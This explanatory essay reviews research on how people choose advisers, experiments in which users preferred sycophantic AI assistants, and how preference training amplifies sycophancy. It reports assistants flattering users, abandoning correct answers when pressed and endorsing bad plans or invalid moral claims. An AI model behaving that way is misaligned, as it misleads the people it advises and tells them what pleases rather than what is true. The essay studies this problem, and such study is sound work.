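When the expert that favored red was more reliable, people chose the one that favored blue in only 24 percent of decisions. They usually chose the red-favoring expert even when blue was so likely from the start that the other expert would have been more useful. This is encouraging because it suggests that people will consult a dissenting source if they know it is better. But they made poor use of advice that went against an expert's own leaning. An expert that favored blue would say "red" only if it knew the ball was red, yet even in the condition where people handled this best, they guessed blue 14.5 percent of the time.

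### Judging advisers by whether they agree

Participants in that experiment knew how reliable each expert was. Ruth usually has to work out an adviser's reliability for herself, and one of her few clues is whether the adviser agrees with her.

A person can rationally treat an adviser's agreement as a sign that it is reliable. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) showed this for news outlets. Suppose half of all advisers are infallible and the other half are right 60 percent of the time. Ruth is 70 percent sure that kennels, rather than neutering, are best in her own town, and she asks an adviser. If it says "kennels", the chance that it is infallible rises from 50 to 56 percent. If it says "neutering", the chance falls to 39 percent. It falls because, given what she believes, an infallible adviser would probably have said "kennels", not because she is punishing disagreement.

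A source that wants a good reputation therefore has some reason to tell people what they already think. Gentzkow and Shapiro find that this distortion shrinks as people become more likely to learn the truth afterwards, and disappears if they are certain to learn it. That would help explain why news about sports results and the weather is less slanted than news about the effects of economic policy.

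In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) studied how people judge advisers when they aren't told the right answers. Participants saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second, decided which held more, heard a virtual adviser's opinion and then gave a final answer. Half of them learned after each round whether they had been right. When the advisers' errors were independent of the participants' own, people could tell good advisers from bad ones even without this feedback.

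A person who wants the truth may choose a like-minded adviser because agreement can be a sign of accuracy. Two people who are each right more often than not will tend to agree. If a person is right with probability a and their adviser with probability b, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Jaquiery's *Psychology of advisor choice*, a thesis chapter, gives figures for participants who are right 71 percent of the time. They agree with an adviser that is 80 percent accurate in about 63 percent of cases, and with one that is 60 percent accurate in about 54 percent. A 20-point gap in accuracy produces a gap of only 8 or 9 points in agreement, but people can notice it over enough questions.

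By the same formula, the method fails if Ruth is right only half the time, because she will agree equally often with every adviser. If she is right only 40 percent of the time, she will agree with the better adviser in 44 percent of cases and with the worse one in 48 percent. She would then trust the worse one, and keep trusting it, because nothing in her experience would reveal the mistake.

It also fails when an adviser and the person they advise make the same errors, because they will agree even when both are wrong. Pescetelli and Yeung found that trust became distorted in such cases if people received no feedback. They expect shared errors to be common among people who rely on the same incomplete information, as in closed online groups. An AI that learned much of its ethics from Ruth's own culture might share her errors for the same reason.

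Some people may choose a like-minded adviser without estimating accuracy at all. Without feedback, participants gave more weight to advisers who agreed with them more often, even when those advisers were no more accurate than the others. Jaquiery points out that participants might be using agreement as a proxy for accuracy, or might simply enjoy agreement when they lose nothing by it.

A small bias in a person's own reasoning can badly distort whom she trusts. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) models people who never observe the truth and judge sources against their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be unbiased. The distortion is worst when that reasoning is weak. Suppose Ruth's conclusions on a set of hard questions have a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth, and also 0.1 with what dog lovers like to believe. A perfectly accurate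 source will then match her conclusions no better than a source that merely repeats those beliefs. If those are her only two sources, she can't tell which one is accurate by comparing them with her own conclusions.

In the model, using a variety of sources can leave distrust and disagreement unchanged or even make them worse, because people judge every source by the same faulty standard. The model's examples are disputes about fact, such as whether masks prevent disease. Ethics could be a harder case if people's moral reasoning is at least as noisy and open to bias as their reasoning about facts.

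### Disagreeing about everything at once

The philosopher Adam Elga reaches a related conclusion about moral disagreement in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), starting from a position that seems to demand great humility. Under his equal weight view, when an adviser disagrees with you, you should be only as confident in your answer as you would have been, before thinking the question through, that you would be right if the two of you disagreed. If you considered the adviser your equal, that means 50 percent.

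Elga argues that you shouldn't favor your own view when you disagree with someone whose judgment is as good as yours. Suppose you and a friend are equally good judges of horse races, and you see different winners. If you could reasonably stay 70 percent sure that you were right, then over a long series of such disagreements you could become extremely confident that you were the better judge just by counting them, without checking a single result, which Elga finds absurd.

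Critics worry that this would force people to suspend judgment on every controversial question, because some intelligent, honest and well-informed person always disagrees. Elga answers with the example of Ann and Beth, two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions. She therefore has no reason to expect Beth to be right about abortion, and doesn't have to treat her as an equal on the subject.

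If Ann and Beth disagreed about a multiplication problem, Ann could judge Beth by her training and past results, which don't depend on the disputed answer. When they disagree about abortion, most of what Ann would use to judge Beth is part of the same dispute. Beth's intelligence doesn't solve this problem, and an AI's might not either. Ruth could admire an AI adviser's discoveries in mathematics and still discount what it says about dogs if it seems to her to be wrong about animals, family and duty.

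Ruth should give more weight to dissent from an adviser that shares most of her moral views. Elga and Calvert reach this conclusion separately. In Calvert's argument, a "no" from such an adviser is strong evidence because it is unlikely to be a mistake. In Elga's, such an adviser is the only dissenter Ruth already has reason to consider a good judge.

The danger is that people may dismiss disagreement too easily. *Persistent disagreement*, an essay in the magazine *Seminar*, illustrates this with two paleontologists, Jack and Jill. If Jack can easily dismiss Jill's opinion, her disagreement gives him no reason to re-examine his own view, seek more evidence or improve his methods. The problem is worse when a person's moral views are all connected and all wrong. A slaveholder could have discounted the abolitionists because he thought they were also mistaken about race, property and scripture.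 His views on those subjects were unreasonable too, but that would not have helped him notice he was wrong.

### When no outcome reveals who was right

Ruth's committee can pay for neutering and count the stray dogs five years later, but if an adviser persuades her that pigs matter as much as dogs, no count will show whether the adviser was right. This makes all the inferences described above riskier. If her starting view is false, no bad result will reveal it. Agreement remains one of the few signs of an adviser's quality, and the related questions she uses to judge an adviser are as hard to check as the original one.

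She can still verify the facts an adviser cites and check whether its principles contradict one another. Suppose it once pointed out her inconsistency about the shelter abroad, and she came to agree. That would be a small success by her own standards, and several of them would give the adviser a track record of sorts. But the record would cover only facts and logic, and she would have to assume that the same ability extends to judging which goals are worth pursuing.

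If being right means matching a person's idealized values, her later opinions also give her some slow feedback on the advice she received. After years of thought, she may come to agree with what an adviser told her, though the adviser may have shaped that thinking. If moral realists are correct, even a lifetime of reflection might not reveal the moral facts.

Ruth can therefore be sincere, careful and good at weighing evidence, and still choose an adviser that shares her mistakes. Making people less defensive would not prevent this.

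### Advisers that work harder because they disagree

Some economic theory favors advisers who disagree with the decision maker. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser that has to work to find evidence. In the main case, the adviser and the decision maker want the same thing but start with different opinions about the facts. The adviser chooses how hard to look and then whether to reveal what it finds, but it can't fake evidence.

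An adviser that disagrees with the decision maker has two extra reasons to look for evidence. It expects the evidence to support its own opinion and so persuade the decision maker. It also knows that if it presents no evidence, the decision maker may suspect it of hiding something, and good evidence prevents that. An adviser that already agrees has less to gain from looking.

But an adviser with a different opinion is also more tempted to withhold evidence that hurts its case. Che and Kartik show that the decision maker should still choose an adviser with at least some difference of opinion if the range of advisers is wide enough. She also has to make the decision herself. If she lets the adviser decide, it no longer needs to persuade anyone and has less reason to work.

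Their result doesn't contradict Calvert's, because the two start from different assumptions.

| | Calvert: choose a like-minded adviser | Che and Kartik: choose some disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| What the adviser provides | A brief recommendation | Evidence the decision maker can check |
| Where its information comes from | It already has it | It has to work for it |
| Who in effect decides | The adviser, when its advice is followed | The decision maker |
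| Main risk | The decision maker's starting view is wrong | The adviser hides unhelpful evidence |

It is unclear which column describes AI better. An AI can lay out evidence for its user to check, which fits Che and Kartik. But it may not need to disagree with its user to search thoroughly. How thoroughly it searches depends on its training and on how much computing the company will pay for, and Ruth could tell it to look for the best case against kennels. The benefit of disagreement may therefore be smaller with an AI than with a human employee. It would be larger if assistants tended to stop looking once they found enough to support what the user already thought.

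In the main case of each theory, the adviser wants what the decision maker wants, so neither theory gives Ruth a reason to consult an adviser with different goals. Models in which the adviser has its own agenda give her reasons not to. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an aligned but less informed adviser, a better informed but more biased one, or both. If the bias is moderate, the leader may drop the aligned adviser to keep the better informed one truthful. If the bias is large enough, the leader gives up the better informed one.

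If an AI reasoned about ethics better than Ruth and concluded that dogs shouldn't come first, it would look to her much like that informed but biased adviser. She would find it hard to tell whether it had better values or a bias against dogs, so she might reject it even if she wasn't looking for agreement.

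## Which AI advisers people choose when they can compare them

People may prefer an AI adviser that takes their side, either because disagreement upsets them or because they take agreement as a sign of accuracy. Researchers have recently tested for this preference by giving people assistants that differ in how readily they agree, and recording which ones people like, trust and want to use again. Most of these experiments concern personal advice, opinions on policy or economic choices. One uses advisers built around people's values, but none that questions those values.

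### Three advisers without labels

In the most direct test, 54.6 percent of 500 people chose to continue with a sycophantic AI over a neutral or a challenging one. Ibrahim and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked each person to describe a situation they wanted advice on and discuss it with all three assistants. The assistants all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and were labelled only Models A, B and C, and people were not told how they differed. The sycophantic one was instructed to agree with and support the user's views. The neutral one offered several perspectives, and a second step deleted any validating language from its answers. The challenging one questioned the user's views and pointed out flaws in their reasoning.

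Random choice would have given each assistant a third of the votes. The reported test statistic implies that the two less popular assistants received about 25 and 20 percent. So no more than about a quarter of people chose the challenging AI, though nearly half chose something other than the sycophantic one.

People who chose the sycophantic AI were more likely to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said it was the most objective. The wording of the question may have affected people's choices, because the researchers asked which model they would most want to continue talking to. Someone deciding whether to leave a job might enjoy talking to one adviser and still want to hear from another before resigning.

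Each conversation lasted only three exchanges, which gave people little time to come to value a challenging adviser. But the sycophantic AI remained appealing in a second study, in which Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They assigned people to one of the three styles or to no AI. Those with an AI had up to 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, chosen because uncritical support could do harm. People with the sycophantic AI consistently felt better understood, found the conversations more helpful and were readier to act on the advice. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family, and they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point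 scale).

The same study gives a little evidence that people can tolerate a challenging AI. About 84 percent of participants who had an AI completed all 12 sessions, and the dropout rate didn't differ significantly between the three styles. However, the researchers paid them to finish, so this doesn't show that they would have kept using a challenging assistant at home.

### Approval or condemnation

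*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines advice about conflicts with other people. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute where users of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In a third experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI over eight rounds of live chat. The AI either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

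People rated the approving replies about 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the approving AI more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. Each participant used only one of the two AIs, so they rated it rather than choosing between them.

The approval affected how people saw the conflict. After the live chat, those with the approving AI rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends. In messages to the other person in the dispute, about half of those who received approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who received disapproval.

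However, the disapproving AI was harsh. According to a 2025 preprint of the same research, its instructions for the live chat were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The approving AI endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial assistants did, so the study compared something like an ordinary assistant with one that condemned users whatever they had done. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so the condemnation was probably often unfair. People had good reason to dislike an adviser that always condemns, since it is no more informative than one that always approves. Given such an extreme contrast, a 13 percent difference in willingness to return seems modest.

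Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version to compare with. They found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Suppose Ruth tells an AI that she has stopped speaking to a fellow volunteer and asks how to word an email to the others. If the AI simply drafts the email, she may think it is on her side.

### Less agreement than usual

Naveed and Fain's experiment does include an ordinary assistant. They gave each of 200 people one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and had them discuss whether social media companies should moderate more, whether a four-day work week should be standard and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. The default version had no instructions about how to treat the user's views. The accuracy-first version judged claims on their merits and disagreed respectfully when appropriate. The other two were mildly and strongly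 sycophantic.

On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the default on respect, 0.64 lower on satisfaction and 0.52 lower on trust. Neither sycophantic version differed significantly from the default on any of these ratings.

The default had little room to become more agreeable. Naveed and Fain also ran it on three standard sets of questions in which an imaginary user states an opinion and the model picks one of two answers. The default agreed with the user 72 to 80 percent of the time, while an impartial model would do so about half the time. In another test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a false answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82 percent of the time, the default 60 percent and the strongly sycophantic version 9 percent.

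This doesn't mean that people knowingly preferred a less accurate assistant. They were discussing opinions, so they had little chance to catch it giving in on a matter of fact. Candor also had no obvious benefit. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with the AI's feedback, and their final drafts were about equally good whichever version they had used.

It is also unclear what people disliked about the accuracy-first version. The instructions changed both its manner and how often it disagreed, and Naveed and Fain say they can't separate the two. It may have seemed cold or made people uncomfortably unsure. Confidence fell in 14 percent of discussions with it, compared with 4 percent of those with the default, although that comparison became uncertain after correcting for the number of tests. Still, people didn't reject it. They gave it average scores of about 3.7 out of 5 for respect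 and satisfaction, and talked to it for about as long as to the others.

### More agreement than usual

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the effects of extra sycophancy on a much larger scale. They gave 1,510 American adults ten tasks each, from a set of 30 that economists commonly study. The tasks included dividing $3 with a stranger, investing in a fund, estimating a tax bill and rating a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. Most of the tasks involved real money.

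After reading a task, participants said which way they were leaning. They then either decided at once or first chatted with an AI for about three minutes. One chatbot imitated an ordinary assistant such as ChatGPT. The other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

About 62 percent of the arguments raised by even the ordinary chatbot supported the user's leaning, compared with 77 percent for the more sycophantic version. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the ordinary chatbot's effect, and 82.3 percent expected people with opposite leanings to end up further apart.

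Without a chat, the two sides' average decisions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth, and each side moved about equally far. The effect was no weaker in tasks with a moral element than in the rest. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no chat.

The most likely explanation is that people can learn from a slanted adviser as long as they know its slant. Suppose Ruth's assistant usually gives her about three arguments for her plan for every two against. If she knows this, an even split should lower her confidence, and only an unusually favorable answer should raise it. The assistant's usual flattery then doesn't affect her, but its facts and objections still do. If a new version gives four arguments for every one against and she doesn't realize it has changed, she will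 be too confident.

Several findings fit this account. People made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer after talking to the ordinary chatbot, and opposite sides moved closer in conversations where it raised more objections or more facts. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer than those who used it less, perhaps because they knew what to expect. But the last two findings are correlations. Frequent users also found the chats more useful, and may have moved closer because they paid more attention.

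These results seem to conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, whose sycophantic AI left people surer that they were right, but the two studies made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared talking to an AI with not talking to one. Cheng and colleagues compared an approving AI with a condemning one, so part of the difference they found may have come from the condemning AI making people more apologetic than they would have been on their own. The topics also differed, and people usually have more pride invested in a quarrel than in their estimate of a tax bill.

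After each chat, participants in the economic tasks rated it and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation, knowing that their choice might count. On average, 65 percent wanted the same one. The extra sycophancy lowered this by 1.5 percentage points, a drop of borderline statistical significance. Participants also rated the more sycophantic chats as slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Running the chatbot on the newer GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o raised the share who wanted the same chatbot by more than 5 points. The newer model affected people's choices over three times as much as the extra sycophancy did, so the result is better evidence of indifference to extra flattery than of dislike of it.

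Participants also chose which tasks to discuss with an AI. They preferred complicated tasks and those with a correct answer, and were somewhat less likely to want a conversation about a moral task, even with only a few dollars at stake. Their number of conversations was limited, so passing over a moral task didn't mean they refused moral advice altogether.

Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether assistants are becoming more sycophantic. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading ones available in September 2026. Every model, on average, raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less one-sided than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less one-sided than its more sycophantic version. They found no upward trend in this one-sidedness since 2024. The test covers only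 each model's first reply, so it would miss an assistant that becomes more agreeable over a long conversation or as it gathers information about its user.

### Do people want today's level of agreement?

The four studies use different baselines, which may explain why their findings on whether people like sycophancy seem to conflict. Default assistants, meaning those left as their developers made them, already lean toward the user. Ibrahim and colleagues had to delete affirming language to make their neutral assistant, so it was probably much less sycophantic than the default. The table shows what each study compared.

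| Study | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral, with affirmation removed, or challenging | Told to support the user's views | More agreeable (54.6% chose it over the other two) |
| Cheng and colleagues | Condemned the user's actions | Approved about as often as commercial assistants | More agreeable (return likelihood 13% higher) |
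| Naveed and Fain | Put accuracy before agreement | Default | More agreeable (satisfaction 0.64 points higher out of 5) |
| Naveed and Fain | Default | Told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Close to the default | Told to make users confident in their leaning | Less agreeable, very slightly (1.5 percentage points) |

In the first three rows, one version was less agreeable than today's assistants usually are, and people liked it less. In the last two, one version was more agreeable than usual, and people were indifferent to it or slightly put off. All five rows are consistent with Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that existing assistants already offer about as much validation as people want.

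But the evidence that people dislike less agreement comes from personal advice, quarrels and policy discussions, while the evidence that they don't want more comes from policy discussions and economic tasks. None of the four studies let people compare a default assistant with a more sycophantic one on a personal problem, where being understood seems to matter most and people might want more agreement than they get now. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test a chatbot less sycophantic than the default, which people might have preferred for their tax estimates. Only Naveed and Fain tested both more and less agreement with the same people and topics, and their four groups were small, with about 50 people each.

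If people do prefer today's level of frankness, habit could be part of the reason. Someone used to an assistant that opens with praise may think one that doesn't is rude. Another possible reason is that companies adjusted their assistants until users stopped complaining. Habit is the more hopeful explanation for anyone who wants people to be challenged more, because people could get used to franker assistants if companies made the change gradually.

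The averages also hide a sizable minority. In the experiment with three unlabeled assistants, between a fifth and a quarter of people chose the one that pointed out flaws in their reasoning about their own lives. For a product with a billion users, the same share would be 200 to 250 million people, though that isn't enough to make challenge the norm.

### What people say they want

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) sorted people's answers to that question by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, appearing in 49 percent of answers. The next category, which combined helpfulness, friendship and love, appeared in 23 percent. Nobody asked for help with meaning in life or inner harmony.

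In the same survey, 18 percent of people objected to AI that is biased or influences its users' opinions, more than objected to any other trait. Ruth might agree with them and still want an AI to tell her the truth about her shelter. If it then argued that dogs shouldn't come first, she could see that as honesty or as the kind of influence she objects to. Even if people generally want truthful AI, we can infer little from that about whether they want it to question their values.

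People also say they look for different things from AI and from friends. In another of their studies, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people how important various kinds of support would be in a conversation about a personal problem. Those who imagined talking to someone close gave much higher ratings to understanding and recognition of their strengths than those who imagined talking to an AI. Ratings for practical advice and new perspectives were about the same in both groups. Yet when people tried the assistants, a majority chose the sycophantic one, mostly because it made them feel understood.

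Some users complain about flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some people were tired of answers that opened by praising the question. Others had noticed that the assistant approved of everything, and a few had tested it deliberately. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a startup gave it bad business ideas to see how it would respond, and it supported them all. People also asked rival chatbots for a second opinion, or rewrote their instructions to get a more critical answer.

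These users were trying to be challenged, at least about their facts and plans. But Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the collection can't show how common such complaints are. They estimated that roughly 9 percent of the discussion expressed serious concern. They also found people who wanted affirmation, particularly those dealing with trauma, mental illness or loneliness.

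People can ask for honesty and sincerely prefer a flatterer if they don't notice the flattery. Participants in the study of personal conflicts often described the approving AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and the preprint reports that people talking to the disapproving AI did so about as often. Someone who believes she behaved well won't find it sycophantic to be told so. People who can't check an answer can mistake agreement for accuracy, as with the news outlets in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model.

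If people prefer agreement mainly because they mistake it for accuracy, the preference should weaken once they learn the truth. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, a registered experiment, can test this. People answer questions about English, mathematics or social groups, then rate an AI's response either before or after they see the correct answer. The AI agrees with their wrong answers 45 percent of the time in one version and 25 percent in the other. If people marked the AI down for false agreement only after seeing the answer, that would suggest they had mistaken agreement for accuracy. If they still liked false agreement after seeing the answer, they would seem to want it for its own sake. The mistake would be harder to correct on questions about what ultimately matters, because no one can reveal the correct answer.

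Participants in the four experiments rated or chose assistants without first being told which one was sycophantic. The results therefore show people's revealed preferences only when they don't know what they are being offered. For a preference to be endorsed, people would have to know that one adviser had been instructed to agree with them, and be content with having chosen it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether labelling sycophantic assistants would change people's choices.

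### An adviser that shares the value but not the decision

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the question of values. The researchers gave 121 British and American adults a standard questionnaire about their values and used the answers to build three AI advisers for each person. Participants then read eight everyday dilemmas and said which adviser they would want to ask if they faced something similar.

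In one dilemma, the user must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. The three advisers gave the following answers to someone who ranks caring for others above achievement.

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares value and decision | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care about your friend | 31% |
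| Shares decision only | Go to the party | It shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Shares value only | Stay home and prepare | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

The most popular adviser used the person's own value to argue for the opposite decision. This fits the earlier argument that dissent from a like-minded adviser carries more weight. Park and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted an alternative based on something they cared about.

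The result is weaker than it first appears because two of the three advisers recommended the same decision, the one the person's values favored. Together those two drew 60 percent of the choices, a majority but less than the 67 percent expected by chance. The two advisers that argued from the person's own value drew 71 percent, also against 67 by chance. People therefore leaned slightly toward advisers that shared their values and slightly away from the decision those values favored. Some may have picked the dissenting adviser because it was the only one with a different answer.

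The researchers also inferred the "favored" decision from the questionnaire instead of asking people what they would do. Someone who generally puts friends first may still think she should prepare for an important presentation, in which case the adviser that seemed to disagree with her actually agreed.

The preference for the dissenting adviser disappeared when Park and colleagues asked whom people would use for new tasks, such as handling a conflict, drafting a message to a friend or choosing a charity. Compared with the first part, choices shifted by 13 percentage points from the adviser that shared only the person's value toward the one that shared both value and decision. People could now also refuse all three advisers, and did so in 12 percent of cases when the AI would only advise, 27 percent when it would draft a message and 38 percent when it would act for them. People may be more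 willing to hear a second opinion than to let the adviser that gave it decide for them. They hadn't seen how the advisers would handle the new tasks, so part of the change may reflect guesswork.

People with stronger values were more likely to turn down all three advisers. The third of participants whose values differed least in strength refused all three in 5 percent of their choices about whom to consult, compared with 17 percent for the third whose values differed most. This analysis was exploratory, but the result resembles the earlier finding that people are more selective about their sources when an issue touches their values. People with the firmest priorities might be the hardest to reach with any kind of adviser.

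None of the three advisers in the experiment told people that their values were mistaken. Even the adviser that argued from achievement didn't say that achievement mattered more than friendship. The most popular adviser disagreed with people only about means, not ends.

### The adviser nobody has offered

Participants in these studies were paid, and most were Americans recruited through the same website, Prolific. Payment keeps people in conversations they might otherwise abandon, so it could hide some of their dislike of being challenged. Most sessions lasted a few minutes and the longest study lasted three weeks, but Ruth might consult the same assistant for years. Over that time she could come to value its frankness, or tire of it and switch. None of these experiments let people choose a chatbot by its declared politics, which would be closer to how politicians pick advisers who share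 their outlook.

The bigger gap is that no adviser gave people reasons to reconsider what they ultimately cared about. The advisers questioned how people had treated a friend, what they thought of a four-day week and how much of $3 they should share, all of which can involve values.

Other experiments come closer to challenging people's values, but they assign the AI instead of letting people choose it. They can therefore show whether a challenge changes people's minds, but not whether people would seek one. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot tried to shift people's ratings of how immoral an action was, without telling them it was doing so. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people discussed American defense spending with chatbots, some of which framed the facts in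 pacifist or fiscally conservative terms.

A direct test would offer Ruth two advisers that were equally warm, well informed and frank about her mistakes. One would accept her devotion to dogs, and the other would sometimes ask whether dogs should come first. She would be told about this difference, use both for several months and be free to drop either. If she kept the second, that would be much better evidence that people want advisers to challenge their values than any of these experiments provides.

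## How users' ratings train assistants to agree

Ruth can only choose an adviser that questions her priorities if a company builds one. Companies train their assistants partly by rewarding answers that people like, so if people like agreement slightly more than correction, training can turn that slight preference into a strong tendency to agree. The evidence for this comes mostly from factual questions and personal advice, with a little from moral and religious questions.

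### How a small bias grows

A company starts with a model that has learned to predict text, trains it on examples of good answers, and then refines it with ratings. In the refining step, people see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A preference model learns from thousands of these choices to give any answer a score. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

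P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent.

Suppose many users ask about bad fundraising plans, and raters compare two answers to each. One answer approves of the plan and the other explains what is wrong with it, but they are otherwise equally good. If raters prefer the approving answer 55% of the time, the preference model will score approval higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points.

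Next, the company adjusts the assistant to produce higher-scoring answers, while limiting how far it drifts from its earlier behavior. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes the ideal result of this step. The new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β measures how strongly the training favors higher scores. If the assistant used to approve of half the bad plans, the 0.2-point gap has the following effect.

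| Training pressure (β) | Share of bad plans the assistant approves |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

At β = 1, the assistant approves as often as the raters preferred approval. At higher values it exaggerates their preference, because training favors whichever answer raters choose more often, even if the margin is small. Raters chose the correction 45% of the time, but at β = 20 the assistant almost never gives one.

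The effect depends on how the assistant behaved beforehand. If it had approved of only 1 percent of bad plans, a β of 10 would raise that to just 7 percent. Ratings therefore have the most influence where the assistant could easily approve or object, as it might on a contested moral question.

Strong dislikes can also outweigh mild preferences. Suppose raters favor the approving answer by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons but reject it by 95 to 5 in a tenth. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, the effect of mild training depends on the average of the log-odds. The one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins, so the training would make the assistant more critical. People's distaste for blatant falsehoods may protect them in this way. It would give Ruth less protection from an assistant that agrees dogs should come first, because few raters would find that agreement outrageous.

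Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available preference models favor agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. They suspect that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, since that person may share the misconception. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chatbots collect ratings from the people who asked the questions.

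### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed early on that ratings favor agreement, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and often abandoned correct answers when challenged. In 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training, a match with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chances of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

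The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 rated a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually rated a correction that explained the user's mistake above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still rated the sycophantic answer higher in 45 percent of cases. Some of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a preference against curt answers. Sharma and colleagues also found that training an assistant to score well on this preference model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

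Two studies from late 2026 suggest that ratings are a smaller part of the problem than many researchers had assumed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated deserved from undeserved agreement in three large collections of ratings. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer won than the less agreeable one.

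| Collection and raters | All claims | Contested moral or interpersonal claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: paid workers imagining they had asked the question | +10.6 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena: users of a public website | +8.6 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment: raters in five countries, chosen for diverse values | +1.5 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and it was often strongest where the user was right. The results for moral claims are more worrying, because visitors to Chatbot Arena rewarded agreement much more on these than in general, even when an AI grader judged the claim invalid. Raters in the Community Alignment project did not show this pattern, so the bias seems to depend heavily on who the raters are and what they think their job is. A company that wanted its assistant to challenge people could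 start by choosing different raters.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. They tested three small models whose developers had released a copy from every stage, using three tests, covering facts, opinions and personal advice. Most of the sycophancy was present before any training on preferences. That training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On the opinion test, which covered politics, philosophy and AI research, the models sided with the user about 72 percent of the time when they had learned only to predict text, and 80 to 92 percent after training on example answers.

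These results are evidence against the idea that ratings create sycophancy from nothing, but they don't rule out that ratings contribute to it. Developers often take their example answers from existing models, which earlier ratings may have shaped. The three models also didn't learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by hundreds of millions of users. If raters had strongly disliked sycophancy, training on their preferences should have removed much of it, but it mostly didn't.

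Replacing human raters with AI graders doesn't necessarily reduce undeserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for qualities such as supportiveness. The rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" users' views, and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. A small model trained on such rules showed 39.9 percent undeserved agreement, compared with 36.9 percent for rules that favored the opposite qualities. The researchers had picked 20 qualities likely to cause trouble. Among 20 random qualities, some increased undeserved agreement and others reduced it.

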